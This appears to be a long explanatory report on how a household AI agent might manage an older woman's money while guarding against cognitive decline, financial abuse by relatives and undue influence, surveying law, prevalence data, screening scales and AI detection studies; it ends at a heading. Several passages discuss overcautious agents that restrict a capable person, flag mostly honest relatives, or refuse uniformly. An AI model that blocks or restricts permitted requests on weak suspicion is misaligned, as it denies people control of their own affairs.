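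If an agent is too quick to report signs of mental decline, a capable person can lose control of her own life. If Ruth paid two bills late and the agent told her son Daniel that she was showing signs of dementia, he might use the message to justify taking over, and Ruth might stop telling the agent about her mistakes. The bills could have been late because her bank replaced a card and the automatic payments stopped.

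The agent should usually start by talking to Ruth. It could tell her that she has paid the same charity three times this month, ask whether she meant to, and offer to request a refund. If the problems continue, it could suggest that she see a doctor, since some causes of confusion are treatable. It shouldn't reduce her access, label her as incapable or tell her relatives unless she has agreed or the law requires it.

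For a large decision such as the loan, the agent can ask Ruth to explain it in her own words, which is how doctors check understanding. If she can't, the agent should explain it more simply and ask her again another day. If she still can't, it has a good reason not to arrange the loan until a professional has seen her. The pause would apply only to the loan, which puts her house at risk, and the agent should keep paying her electricity bill when she asks.

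An agent can also hide signs of decline that it might otherwise notice. Once it pays Ruth's bills automatically, she can't miss a payment, so her family should no longer take a perfect payment record as evidence that she is managing well. Automatic payment is still worthwhile for most people.

### Helping Ruth decide for herself

Families often take over gradually. The carers studied in *Dementia and patient safety in the community* commonly helped with banking from the early stages, sometimes before anyone knew about the dementia, and mostly without formal access to the accounts. Doing everything for a relative is often easier than helping them do it themselves, and an AI agent makes doing everything even easier.

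In a supported decision-making agreement, an adult chooses people to help her make decisions, but they get no authority to decide for her. Texas passed the first US law recognising these agreements in 2015, and other states have followed. Appelbaum similarly suggests bringing in a trusted friend or adviser when fear or anxiety stops a patient from taking in information.

An agent could be very good at some of this. It can explain the loan as many times as Ruth likes without getting impatient, and it can keep the terms on the screen so that she doesn't have to remember them while she compares the loan with her savings. But whoever explains a choice can also steer it. If Daniel has set up the agent, or the agent earns money from purchases, Ruth should be able to hear from someone else.

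Simpler choices help too. Instead of asking Ruth what to do with $90,000, the agent could ask whether she wants to keep next year's living costs in an account she can use at any time. She could also have a separate account with $200 a week to spend without anyone checking. People with dementia often still care about their money. In *The digitalisation of finance management skills in dementia since the COVID-19 pandemic*, carers described relatives in the early stages who were still keen to know about interest rates and when their pensions would arrive. The carers supervised online banking but kept them involved.

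Ruth can also set limits while she is well. She might tell the agent to wait two days before paying anyone new more than $500, and to call Maya if Ruth tries to borrow against the house. Unlike a springing power of attorney, these limits don't depend on anyone finding her incapable. Limits she chose herself are also easier to accept than limits Daniel imposes five years later.

She should probably do this soon. Nicholas and colleagues cite research in which 80% of the people who managed a couple's money kept doing so after cognitive decline consistent with dementia.

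Finally, she can write down what she wants and why. A note saying "keep the gardener, because I like talking to him" would help an attorney more than a list of approved payments, because if the gardener retired, the attorney would still know that she valued the company.

### When Ruth objects to her own earlier instructions

Suppose Ruth tells the agent never to let her lend anyone more than $1,000, whatever she says later. Three years on, she wants to lend a friend $5,000 and is furious that the agent won't send it. Philosophers call an instruction like hers a Ulysses contract, after the hero who told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders.

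If Ruth still has capacity for this decision, she can change her mind. The agent may remind her of what she wrote, but it is her money, and an instruction to a piece of software doesn't bind her. The case is harder if she no longer has capacity and still objects.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that earlier wishes should prevail. He distinguished people's interest in pleasant experiences from their interest in living by their own idea of a good life. A person with severe dementia can still enjoy things, but in his view can no longer judge what makes their life as a whole go well. Respecting Ruth's autonomy would therefore mean following the judgement she made while she was still capable of it.

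The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that people who write such instructions know little about what life with dementia will be like, and that others should care about the person now in front of them. In 1999 the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disputed Dworkin's picture of dementia. She argued that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, even when they can't work out how to act on those values, and that others should help them do so.

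Under English law, Ruth's past and present wishes both count and neither automatically prevails, though the Act requires particular attention to anything relevant she wrote while she had capacity. Her note about loans would be evidence of her wishes but wouldn't be binding, because she can make a binding advance decision only to refuse medical treatment. The American rule about her reasonable expectations doesn't settle the matter either when she has expressed two opposite ones.

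The purpose of the instruction should matter. Ruth wrote the lending limit for this situation, to protect money she may need for her own care, so the agent has good reason to keep to it. Suppose instead that she had told the agent to save $50,000 for Daniel's daughter, and was now miserable in a shared care-home room and begging for a private one. Holding her to that instruction would make her suffer for somebody else's benefit. Dworkin might accept that result, but Dresser's argument seems much stronger here.

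The agent also can't reliably tell whether Ruth has lost capacity or simply changed her mind, so an absolute rule, such as a limit she can never lift, would sometimes lock a capable woman out of her own money. It would be better to let her tighten the limit at once but raise it only after a week and a conversation with someone she has chosen. This would delay her by a week if she is well, but it would give the person she chose a chance to notice a decline before the money is gone.

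## How common financial abuse by relatives is

The person Ruth chooses to check her larger payments could misuse her money. Surveys suggest that about one in twenty older Americans are financially abused by a relative each year. In reports from US financial institutions, strangers account for about four-fifths of cases. But AARP (2023), an organisation for older Americans, estimates that people the victim knows take nearly three-quarters of the money. These sources count different things, and none measures how many relatives who help with money are dishonest.

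### What older people say in surveys

Acierno and colleagues (2010) telephoned 5,777 Americans aged 60 and over for the National Elder Mistreatment Study, and 5.2% reported current financial abuse by a family member. Yon and colleagues (2017) pooled surveys from many countries and estimated that 6.8% of older people had experienced financial abuse in the past year, though the surveys' definitions varied.

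Surveys can pick up abuse that the victim has never mentioned to a bank or the police, but they miss some of the people most at risk. *Estimated Incidence and Factors Associated With Risk of Elder Mistreatment* (Burnes, Hancock and colleagues, 2021) followed people in New York State who were living at home and cognitively intact at the start of the study. That would have excluded people who already had advanced dementia, whose relatives probably handled all their money. Other victims may not know that money is missing, or may keep quiet because the abuser is in the next room. Surveys can also overcount abuse, for example if a parent forgets making a gift and describes it as theft.

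A 2017 review by Burnes and colleagues estimated that 5.4% of older Americans are victims of fraud or scams each year. So in surveys, financial abuse by relatives is roughly as common as fraud by strangers.

The questions a survey asks probably have a considerable effect on how much financial abuse it finds. *Psychometric Properties of a Novel Measure of Financial Abuse of Older Adults* (Hancock, Pillemer and colleagues, 2022) describes financial abuse as one of the most commonly reported forms of elder abuse. However, among the 2,364 older victims in a Canadian study, *Risk factors for elder abuse severity*, only 13.4% had experienced financial abuse, while 88.1% had experienced emotional abuse.

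Financial abuse by a relative may harm more than the victim's finances. Hernandez-Tejada, Acierno and colleagues (2019), in *National Elder Mistreatment Study Wave II*, surveyed 774 older adults and found that victims of financial abuse were more likely to have depression, anxiety and poor health. The link with depression was particularly strong when a relative was responsible. These findings don't show whether the abuse or the depression came first, and a depressed person may be easier to exploit.

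### Bank reports and complaints

US financial institutions must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. FinCEN's *Elder Financial Exploitation*, a 2024 analysis, covers 155,415 reports from the year ending June 2023, involving about $27 billion. Roughly 80% concerned scams by strangers and 20% theft by someone the victim knew.

The $27 billion includes attempted payments and some duplicates, so it isn't a total of losses. FinCEN also warns that institutions may detect theft less often than scams, so the split doesn't necessarily mean scams are more common. A transfer from a mother to her son usually doesn't look suspicious, unlike one to an unknown account abroad. Banks have to report suspicious transactions only when they add up to at least $5,000, so a son who took $80 a week could stay below the threshold for more than a year.

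The median scam report involved $33,499, compared with $23,762 for theft. The average for theft was $98,863, but FinCEN notes that it falls to $70,695 without two very large reports. For two reports to change the average that much, it must be based on only about 200 reports, so it is an unreliable guide to how much relatives take.

By contrast, in reports from 2013 to 2017, losses were larger for theft by people the victim knew than for scams, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FinCEN issues analysis of increasing elder financial exploitation* (2024). Scams may have grown since then, but the mix of institutions filing reports also changed. Money services businesses, such as money transfer companies, filed 58% of the earlier reports and 15% of the later ones.

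Complaint data are even less informative about abuse by relatives. In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), people aged 60 and over made 201,266 complaints about internet crime and reported losing $7.7 billion. The FBI's *長者欺詐*, a Chinese-language leaflet on elder fraud, lists the ten costliest types of crime in those complaints. Investment fraud comes first, at $3.5 billion. Theft by relatives isn't on the list, which is unsurprising because a woman whose son misuses her debit card is unlikely to report him to an internet crime centre.

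The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received 469,597 fraud reports from people aged 60 and over in 2025. About 123,000 of them reported losing money, just over $3 billion in total, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026). Only about 46% of the FTC's fraud reports gave the person's age, so the number of older people who complained was probably higher. Adding the FBI and FTC totals could count some losses twice, because the FTC's database also includes reports from law enforcement.

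### How unreported cases change the estimates

AARP estimates that older Americans lose $28.3 billion a year to financial exploitation, with people the victim knows taking $20.3 billion of it, by AARP's count. It worked with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, on a formula that AARP used to allow for cases nobody reports. In principle, such an adjustment divides the reported losses by the share of victims who report:

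estimated losses = reported losses ÷ share of victims who report

According to AARP, 87.5% of victims never report abuse by someone they know, compared with a third when the abuser is a stranger. At these rates, there are eight cases of abuse by a relative or friend for every one reported, compared with one and a half for strangers.

AARP's totals fit this arithmetic. Dividing $20.3 billion by 8 gives about $2.5 billion in reported losses to people the victim knew, and dividing the remaining $8 billion by 1.5 gives about $5.3 billion in reported losses to strangers. Strangers therefore took about two-thirds of the reported money, and relatives, friends and carers account for most of the total only because of the adjustment for unreported losses. If 75% of their victims did not report the loss, instead of 87.5%, the estimate for people the victim knew would halve to about $10 billion. The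 method also assumes that the average unreported loss is about as large as the average reported one.

AARP is surely right to adjust upward for unreported cases, because a mother who reports her son to the police can lose her relationship with him, and perhaps her carer too. But nobody knows precisely how large the adjustment should be. *Under the Radar*, a 2011 study in New York State, found about 44 cases of financial exploitation for every one that official agencies knew of, which would mean a far larger adjustment than AARP's.

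Adjusting for underreporting, the FTC estimates that older people lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion to fraud in 2025. The FTC acknowledges that it doesn't understand the scale of underreporting well, particularly for large losses (Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*).

| Source | What it counts | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Elder Mistreatment Study | People aged 60 and over who describe abuse by a relative | 5.2% | Misses people who can't or won't discuss it |
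| FinCEN | Suspicions that financial institutions report | 155,415 reports; $27 billion, including attempts | Misses theft that looks like ordinary family spending |
| FBI | Complaints about internet crime | 201,266 complaints; $7.7 billion | Covers little theft by relatives |
| FTC figures in Rijo | Fraud complaints that give an age of 60 or over | 469,597 reports; $3 billion | Most victims never complain |
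| AARP | Estimated losses, reported and unreported | $28.3 billion a year | Depends heavily on assumed reporting rates |

The survey figure is the most useful of these for a household agent because it counts people and is specifically about relatives. The dollar totals mostly show how much money is at stake.

### Who takes the money, and how

Adult children were responsible for nearly 40% of the thefts that FinCEN reviewed by hand, more than any other group. They tended to live near the parent. Professional carers came next, and several had access to the older person's bank details or chequebook. Neighbours and financial advisers accounted for very few cases.

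The methods were simple:

- sending money through the victim's online banking, or tricking the victim into sending it
- writing cheques from the victim's chequebook, and forging the signature or getting the victim to sign
- buying things with the victim's credit or debit card
- withdrawing cash at a machine, or taking the victim to the bank to withdraw it
- paying their own bills from the victim's account
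- wiring money, which was the least common method but often involved large sums.

Most of these are also things an honest son does for his mother. When Daniel pays an electricity bill from Ruth's account, he is helping her if the bill is for her house and stealing if it is for his. FinCEN found that the people responsible made little or no effort to hide where the money went, so an agent could often tell the difference by checking the address on the bill.

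Joint accounts and powers of attorney make theft easier because they give a relative access that looks legitimate. In Quest CE's *New report shows alarming cost of financial exploitation*, the AARP report's author says that people who know the victim tend to gain access gradually, for example by becoming a joint owner or getting power of attorney. FinCEN's figures don't show how often this happens, because they group thieves by relationship to the victim, not by legal role.

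Thieves and scammers also tend to use methods that avoid bank staff. When victims came into a branch, staff sometimes noticed that the victims were nervous or that their conversation with the other person was odd, but an AI agent sees neither of these signs.

### Abuse by attorneys

England and Wales have unusually detailed figures on complaints about attorneys because the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) registers lasting powers of attorney and investigates how attorneys use them. Its *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) records 13,183 concerns in a year, 17% more than the year before. The office accepted 3,645 of them for investigation and referred the rest to other services.

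The office closed 2,982 investigations during the year. About 13% led to action in the Court of Protection, and another 5% ended in an alternative such as asking the attorney to submit new accounts later. The other 82% needed no further action, either because the investigation had resolved the problem or because there was no evidence of wrongdoing. The office doesn't say how many closed for each reason, so the 82% isn't a rate of false accusations.

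The register held more than 10.6 million powers, so there was about one concern for every 800. This isn't the rate of abuse. Many registered powers aren't in use yet, which makes the rate look lower than it is among active attorneys, and a person who has lost capacity may be unable to complain about their attorney. But the concerns also cover court-appointed deputies as well as attorneys, and neglect as well as money.

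Two of the office's cases show how hard it can be to judge an attorney from the outside. In one, the attorneys failed to hand over accounts. Bank records showed that the donor was in debt, and the office concluded that the attorneys had probably misused the money and neglected the donor, who had suffered serious injuries. The court revoked their powers.

In the other case, a care home tried to evict a donor because the attorneys hadn't paid the fees or provided financial information. The office found no mismanagement. The attorneys had struggled to decide whether to sell the donor's house, and paid the debt once they had help. An agent that saw only the unpaid fees and unanswered letters could easily have mistaken the second family for the first. Even the investigators needed an average of 198 working days, or about nine months, to finish a case.

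The United States has no national register of powers of attorney, so it would be much harder to calculate even this rough rate there.

### Economic abuse between partners

Financial abuse affects younger adults too. One partner may take the other's wages, demand receipts for every purchase, stop them from working or run up debts in their name. English law calls this economic abuse. The Domestic Abuse Act 2021 defines it as behaviour that substantially harms someone's ability to get, use or keep money or other property, or to obtain goods or services.

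In Australia's 2021–22 Personal Safety Survey, 16% of women and 7.8% of men said that a partner they lived with had economically abused them since the age of 15. In the UK, a survey published in 2025 by the charity Surviving Economic Abuse found that about 15% of women had experienced economic abuse by a current or former partner in the past year. Differences between the surveys probably explain why the British figure for one year is so close to the Australian figure for all the years since age 15. The British survey included partners who had never lived with the victim, and it probably counted a wider range of behaviour.

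Debt is a particular danger because it can outlast the relationship. Adams, Littwin and Javorka (2020) surveyed 1,823 women who had called the US National Domestic Violence Hotline. About 52% said a partner had put debt in their name through fraud or pressure. These women were already seeking help for abuse, so the figure does not measure how common such debt is among couples in general.

A household agent could make this kind of control easier. Suppose Daniel holds the subscription and tells the agent to alert him whenever his wife, Priya, spends more than $20. The couple may have agreed to this because they are saving for a new roof, or Daniel may be using the alerts to control her. If someone uses Priya's login to request a $15,000 loan in her name, the agent can identify the account but can't detect whether Daniel forced her to make the request. Requiring her fingerprint wouldn't help,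 because he could force her to give it.

### Most relatives who help are honest

Adult children make up 40% of the thieves in FinCEN's reports whom the victims knew. This figure doesn't measure how likely adult children are to steal. They are also the people most likely to help an ageing parent with money, so they would appear often in the reports even if very few were dishonest. Only about 20% of FinCEN's reports concern theft by someone the victim knew, so adult children appear as thieves in roughly 8% of all reports.

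In the National Elder Mistreatment Study, 5.2% of older people reported current financial abuse by a relative. The rate could be higher among those whose relatives handle their money, because many respondents managed their own. But even if it were 10%, nine in ten of those families would have an honest helper.

An agent that suspected every helpful relative would therefore usually be wrong. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 helpers are abusive, and that an agent's warning system catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the honest ones. It would flag 40 abusers and 95 honest relatives, so about 70% of its warnings would be false. The accuracy figures are invented, but any system that checks mostly honest people would face the same difficulty. Asking an honest relative about a payment does much less damage than accusing them.

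Still, neither kinship nor formal authority proves good faith. Daniel's power of attorney shows that Ruth trusted him when she signed it, and his name on the joint account shows that he can withdraw money. Both also give him an opportunity to steal that a stranger could get only through an elaborate scam. The agent shouldn't treat this access as a reason to suspect him or to skip a check.

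## Telling a free instruction from a coerced one

Even if Ruth owns the $20,000 she wants to give Maya and understands exactly what she would be giving up, she may not be free to refuse. Her message to the agent would look the same whether Maya had asked once over lunch or had phoned every evening for a month and threatened to stop visiting.

Coercion here means using threats, pressure or control to get an instruction. It includes undue influence, the legal idea that best fits Ruth's situation because it covers pressure from people the victim loves and relies on.

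### What counts as undue influence

California's definition is unusually detailed. Under the state's elder abuse law, set out in FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* (2025), undue influence is "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will and produces an unfair result. A court has to consider four factors:

- how vulnerable the victim was, and whether the influencer knew it
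- the influencer's apparent authority, for example as a relative, carer or attorney
- the tactics, such as haste, secrecy, intimidation, affection, or control over medication, sleep or visitors
- the fairness of the result.

An unfair result isn't enough by itself, but *Undue Influence* (Quinn and Heisler, 2019) points out that a judge doesn't have to find all four factors.

The word "excessive" matters because relatives persuade each other all the time. In *Hall v Hall*, an 1868 case about a will, an English judge told the jury that appeals to affection, gratitude or pity were legitimate, but that pressure became undue when it overpowered a person's will without convincing their judgement. So Maya may tell her mother that she is short of money and would be grateful for help, but she may not wear Ruth down until paying is the only way to get some peace.

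Someone who challenges a gift normally has to prove undue influence, which is difficult because it happens without witnesses (California Courts, 2024). Many US courts therefore presume undue influence in some circumstances. They typically require that the giver and the recipient had a confidential relationship, meaning that one trusted the other to look after their interests, and that the recipient helped to arrange a gift that benefited them unduly. The recipient then has to show that the giver acted freely. Being someone's child usually doesn't create a confidential relationship, but acting as their attorney does. A California statute also presumes fraud or undue influence in many gifts from dependent adults to their carers, though it exempts close relatives.

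Similarly, in the English case *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords held that an inference of undue influence can arise when one person trusted the other with their affairs and the transaction calls for an explanation. A gift of a third of someone's savings probably calls for one, but an ordinary birthday present doesn't.

A household agent could usefully copy this approach. A presumption determines who has to explain, without implying that anyone has done wrong. If Daniel manages Ruth's money and Ruth asks the agent to pay for his roof, the agent can reasonably seek more evidence of her wishes than it would for a payment to her dentist.

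### What an agent could see of each factor

| Factor | What an agent might see | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Repeated questions, missed bills, a recent payment to a funeral director | Fear, exhaustion, whether Ruth has anyone else to talk to |
| Apparent authority | A power of attorney, joint ownership, who set up the agent | Whom Ruth believes she can't manage without |
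| Tactics | Rushed requests, instructions to keep a payment secret, sudden changes to passwords or contacts | Threats in the kitchen, withheld medication, promises to visit |
| Fairness of the result | The amount, Ruth's remaining savings, her earlier gifts | Unpaid care, old promises, loans in cash |

The agent can see the money more clearly than other evidence of coercion, but an unfair result isn't legally enough to show that someone was coerced. A gift can also look more unfair than it is. If Ruth gives her daughter Maya $20,000 of her $90,000, that 22% looks like a lot until the agent learns that Maya gave up a job to nurse Ruth after an operation.

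Vulnerability and authority don't help much either, because both are present in almost every family in which an adult child helps an ageing parent. An honest Maya differs from a dishonest one mostly in her tactics, which the agent usually can't see.

The exception is when the influencer also uses the agent, because the agent may then have better evidence than anyone else. Suppose Daniel instructs it not to tell his mother about a transfer, or to stop forwarding Maya's messages to her. He may have an innocent reason, such as a surprise party, but secrecy and control over information are both on California's list of tactics.

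Banks have a similar problem with the warning signs in FinCEN's 2022 advisory. Some depend on seeing or hearing the customer, who might seem afraid of a carer or have little chance to speak. Others show up in records, including a sudden change of attorney, new contact details, or steady withdrawals from an account that nobody had used for years. An agent could look for the signs in records, but FinCEN warned that no single sign proves exploitation.

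### Checklists and interviews

Adult Protective Services (APS), the state agencies that investigate elder abuse in the United States, already have tools for this work. The *California Undue Influence Screening Tool (CUIST)* (2016) is a checklist built on the four legal factors. Its items on tactics include isolating the client from visitors, moving into the client's home, and making repeated requests that benefit the influencer. Its items on unfair outcomes include new signatories on bank accounts and gifts excessive for the length of the relationship. An investigator ticks the items that apply on the unscored form, adds examples, and decides with a supervisor what to do.

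Quinn, Nerenberg and colleagues (2017) developed this checklist through focus groups with 33 Adult Protective Services (APS) staff, a pilot with 15, and interviews with elder abuse experts and APS administrators. So it reflects what experienced people look for, but not how often they are right. According to *Susceptibility to Undue Influence*, a review for medical experts in estate disputes, no study had assessed the validity or reliability of the checklist or of any other formal tool for undue influence.

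The Lichtenberg Financial Decision Screening Scale has more evidence behind it. It has ten questions about a decision the person is making, such as whose idea it was, what its purpose is, who benefits most, and whether it changes gifts or bequests they had planned. Most concern the ability to decide, and three come from a longer scale's section on susceptibility to undue influence.

*Reliability and Validity of the Lichtenberg Financial Decision Screening Scale* (Lichtenberg, Teresi and colleagues, 2017) tested the scale on 213 people aged 60 or over. The results imply that the scale flagged 66 of the 79 people whose decision-making worried the interviewer (84%) and 9 of the other 134 (7%). The paper gives slightly different percentages, apparently because the columns in its table are in the wrong order. The "sensitivity" in the table rises as the cutoff becomes stricter, which is impossible.

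These figures don't show that the scale can detect coercion. The researchers compared each score with a judgment by the same interviewer who had asked the questions, and that judgment was about the person's ability to decide. *Validation and Implementation of the Lichtenberg Financial Decision Scales* (Lichtenberg and Shipp, 2020) has the same weakness. In its 445 Michigan APS cases, interviewers agreed with the scale's risk recommendation 88% of the time. Interviewers had concerns about 57 of the 73 people involved in scams, but only 55 of the 119 making gifts.

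The most useful result for an agent may be about the question "Who benefits most from this financial decision?" In *Item response theory analysis of the Lichtenberg Financial Decision Screening Scale*, Teresi, Ocepek-Welikson and Lichtenberg (2017) measured how well each question separated people who could make financial decisions from people who couldn't. This question was among the best when they scored only whether the answer was accurate, but did much less well when the score also depended on who benefited. So it isn't a bad sign if Ruth says that Maya benefits most from the gift, but it is if Ruth thinks that she herself does.

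The longer version, the Lichtenberg Financial Decision Rating Scale, also covers financial awareness, psychological vulnerability and susceptibility to influence. In *Cross-Validation of the Lichtenberg Financial Decision Rating Scale*, Flores and Lichtenberg (2022) gave it to 95 older people and found that total scores were related to executive functioning, the mental skills used in planning and self-control. This supports using the scale to judge decision-making, but not necessarily to detect pressure.

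Another approach measures how vulnerable a person is to exploitation, whatever they are deciding. The Financial Exploitation Vulnerability Scale has 17 questions, including whether money has strained a relationship with a relative or friend, and how likely it is that someone wants to take the person's money without permission. *Evaluating the Hebrew version of the financial exploitation vulnerability scale* (Weissberger, Engel and colleagues, 2026) reviews how accurately the scale has identified victims. Accuracy in these studies is the probability that a randomly chosen victim scores higher than a randomly chosen non-victim, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.81 in the sample of 242 people that the developers used to choose the questions, and 0.68 in a later sample of 114. Such a drop is common when researchers test a scale on new people.

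In the Israeli sample of Weissberger and colleagues, people who said that someone had taken advantage of them financially scored higher on the scale, but so did poorer people. An agent that used the scale might therefore question poor families' payments more often than rich families'.

### Models trained on transactions

A household agent would more naturally start with the payments it can already read. *Medication-Aware Financial Exploitation Detection for Alzheimer's Patients Using Edge-Aware Interaction Risk Modeling* (Akter, Al Amin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 180 people with Alzheimer's disease over 45 days and trained models to detect exploitative payments. A model that used only the amount, payee, time of day and number of recent payments caught 156 of 270 exploitative payments (58%) and raised 198 false alarms, so 44% of its alarms were correct.

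When the researchers then added information about missed medication, the new model caught 173 of the payments, but false alarms rose to 274. The improvement is weak evidence that this information helps, because the simulation made exploitation more likely after a missed dose.

The bigger problem for families is that every exploitative payment in the simulation went to a payee the person had never used before, and this was the model's strongest clue. The simulation therefore included nobody like Daniel, whom Ruth may have been paying for years. A model trained on it would probably flag a payment to a new "investment adviser" but miss a son who doubled the amount he usually received.

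Some research covers abuse by partners. *Shortchanged* (2024) looked for financial abuse by intimate partners in consumer complaints, but people complain only after they realise something is wrong and decide to report it. *Detection of Abuse in Financial Transaction Descriptions Using Machine Learning* (2023) presents a system that finds abusive messages in the descriptions people attach to bank payments. The system flags high-risk cases for staff to review, because both acting and failing to act can be dangerous. An agent could read such messages too, but an abuser who lives with the victim can make threats in person instead.

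### Language models and scams

Language models can often recognise a scam from the conversation. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, 2026) tested models on real scams without training them for the task. Larger models generally did better, and good prompts helped the smaller ones considerably. The system in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) missed 2 of 128 scam conversations and wrongly flagged 4 of 150 harmless ones, all of which began with a wrong number.

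Intervening while a scam is still under way seems harder. *Beyond Detection* (2026) tested models turn by turn on 240 scam conversations and 60 legitimate ones. Qwen2.5-7B never intervened. Llama 3.1-8B intervened in 58 of the scams, but also in 19 of the legitimate conversations. Another model intervened before the unsafe request in half of the scams, with only one false alarm. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B are small, old models, and current ones would probably do better.

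Ghafariasl, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Risk Assessment of Progressive Elder Financial Scams*, trained models small enough to run on a phone, so that private conversations could stay there. After each turn of a conversation, the model rated the scam risk from 0 to 10. The best model was off by 1.56 points on average, but the test used only 40 dialogues, all synthetic, and the reference scores came from another AI model.

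The abusers in these tests were scammers, not relatives, and the models could read what the scammers wrote. An agent won't have a record of what Maya said to her mother over dinner. Good results on scams are a reason to let an agent warn Ruth about a suspicious text message, but not to trust it to judge whether her children are coercing her.

### Language models and coercive control

The closest test to Ruth's situation is in *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026), which uses an invented message from a woman whose boyfriend wants to track her phone. She has already given in and decided that she was wrong to object, and she asks the model to help her write an apology that accepts all the blame. The researchers varied the boyfriend's reasons and his distress, translated the message into nine languages, and collected 3,528 replies from seven models.

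GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to write the letter every time, in every language. They also did nearly everything the researchers wanted from a protective reply: pointing out the controlling behavior, pushing back on her self-blame and affirming her right to privacy. The other five models were much less consistent, together declining outright in 70% of the English conversations but only 20% of the Chinese ones. A family that speaks Chinese at home could get much less protection from the same product than one that speaks English.

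This shows that some models can recognise coercion even when the victim asks for help giving in. But every message described the same kind of surveillance, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. A model that refused to write any apology letter would also have declined every time. The scenario also didn't involve money, and the woman described the pressure in her message, whereas Ruth might write only, "Please send Maya $20,000."

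When the evidence is less clear, models disagree widely. In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 475 Reddit posts about relationships so that the poster and the partner appeared in every combination of genders, then gave the posts to four models. Depending on the combination, the GPT model identified abuse in 12% to 17% of posts and Llama 4 in 31% to 40%. The researchers had no correct answers to compare these results with, so either model could be closer to the truth.

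Llama 4 found abuse in 40% of posts when both people were women, but in 31% when a man described a female partner, even though the stories were otherwise the same. An agent might therefore be slower to notice Priya controlling Daniel's money than Daniel controlling hers.

### Why most alarms would be wrong

As with individual helpers, most alarms about whole households would be false. If the rates are the same, 5% of households are exploited, and the detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Among 10,000 households, it would catch 400 of the 500 exploited ones and raise 950 false alarms, so about 30% of its alarms would be right.

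The general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of households with exploitation, *s* is the share of those cases the detector catches, and *f* is the share of other households it wrongly flags. Reducing *f* helps most:

| Other households wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 950 | 30% |
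| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 1% | 400 | 95 | 81% |

An agent would also check more than once. If it ran the original test every month, and each result were independent of the last, 72% of the honest households would get at least one false alarm within a year. In practice the results wouldn't be independent, and the test would probably keep flagging the same families because something about them, such as a disabled son who needs regular help, looks unusual.

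A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If the agent followed each alarm with another test of the same accuracy, and the two tests' errors were unrelated, 320 true alarms and 95 false ones would remain, so 77% would be right. But the agent would now miss 180 of the 500 cases instead of 100. The errors would probably be related, since illness and dependence can make a family look suspicious on both tests.

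Real results can be worse than this example. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) followed 304 Americans who had answered six questions about financial vulnerability in 2018. By 2022, 19 of them had reported fraud. The 96 people with the highest scores included 12 of these victims, so a warning based on a high score would have been right only 13% of the time. The survey had no question about who committed the fraud, and the figures are imprecise because there were so few victims.

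### Three hard cases

In the simplest case, Daniel types a message from his mother Ruth's login. Ruth hasn't given an instruction, so the agent needs to find out who is writing. A fingerprint check or a phone call would often be enough. Writing style is weaker evidence, because many people with poor eyesight dictate messages to a relative, and Daniel could ask another AI model to imitate his mother.

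If Daniel sits beside Ruth while she types, the fingerprint and the typing are still hers, so neither would show that he is coercing her. Asking on the screen whether she is alone could make things worse, because he can read the question and tell her what to answer.

The third case is the hardest. Maya has pressed her mother for so long that Ruth now agrees, and would tell anyone who asked that the gift was her own idea. The judges in *Etridge* recognised that a person can understand a transaction fully and still be acting under another's influence, so Ruth's understanding of the gift would not prove that she agreed to it freely.

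People scammed by strangers can become just as convinced. *I Don't Think It's a Scam* (2026), a study of discussions about elder fraud on Reddit and the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba, describes families who struggled to protect an older relative's accounts because the relative kept trusting the scammer. Ruth has much better reasons to trust her daughter than those relatives had to trust a stranger.

It may not even be clear whether Ruth's instruction is free. If she gave in at first but has since come to like the idea of helping Maya, the pressure has arguably ended in real persuasion, but not if she agrees only because she is afraid that Maya will stop visiting. An agent can't tell which is true from the payment, and Ruth may not be sure herself.

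### Private check-ins

Talking to Ruth alone is probably the best check. English law relies on the same check when a wife guarantees her husband's business debts. Under *Etridge*, the bank should normally make sure that a solicitor has advised her, and the solicitor should meet her face to face, without her husband.

Lichtenberg and Shipp describe how much difference privacy can make. A 33-year-old woman who had befriended an 88-year-old man was living in his home and had access to his bank accounts. Despite her hostility, an APS worker managed to interview him separately. He didn't understand that she might be taking advantage of him. The worker then asked the woman to answer questions as "assistance" with the case, and her account contradicted his family's so strongly that it exposed what she was doing. A detective who had visited the man and insisted he wasn't vulnerable changed his mind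 after seeing the interviews.

An agent can't send Daniel out of the room, but it could call Ruth when he is usually at work, or begin with a question she can safely answer yes or no, such as whether this is a good time to talk. Daniel may still have her phone, see the notification or read the conversation later. If he learns that Ruth complained about him, he may punish her. The risk is greater for someone like Priya if her husband is violent and monitors her devices.

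Check-ins are safer when they are routine. If the agent calls Ruth before every payment above $5,000, whoever receives it, a call about paying for the roof doesn't show that she has said anything. Honest relatives would also have less reason to feel insulted. Ruth should choose the amount herself while she is well.

Ruth may not be candid even in private. She may protect Maya out of love, or because she is afraid of losing the person who drives her to the doctor. The agent's own checks can also put pressure on her. If it asks three times whether she is sure, she may drop a gift she wanted to make.

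### Questions about reasons

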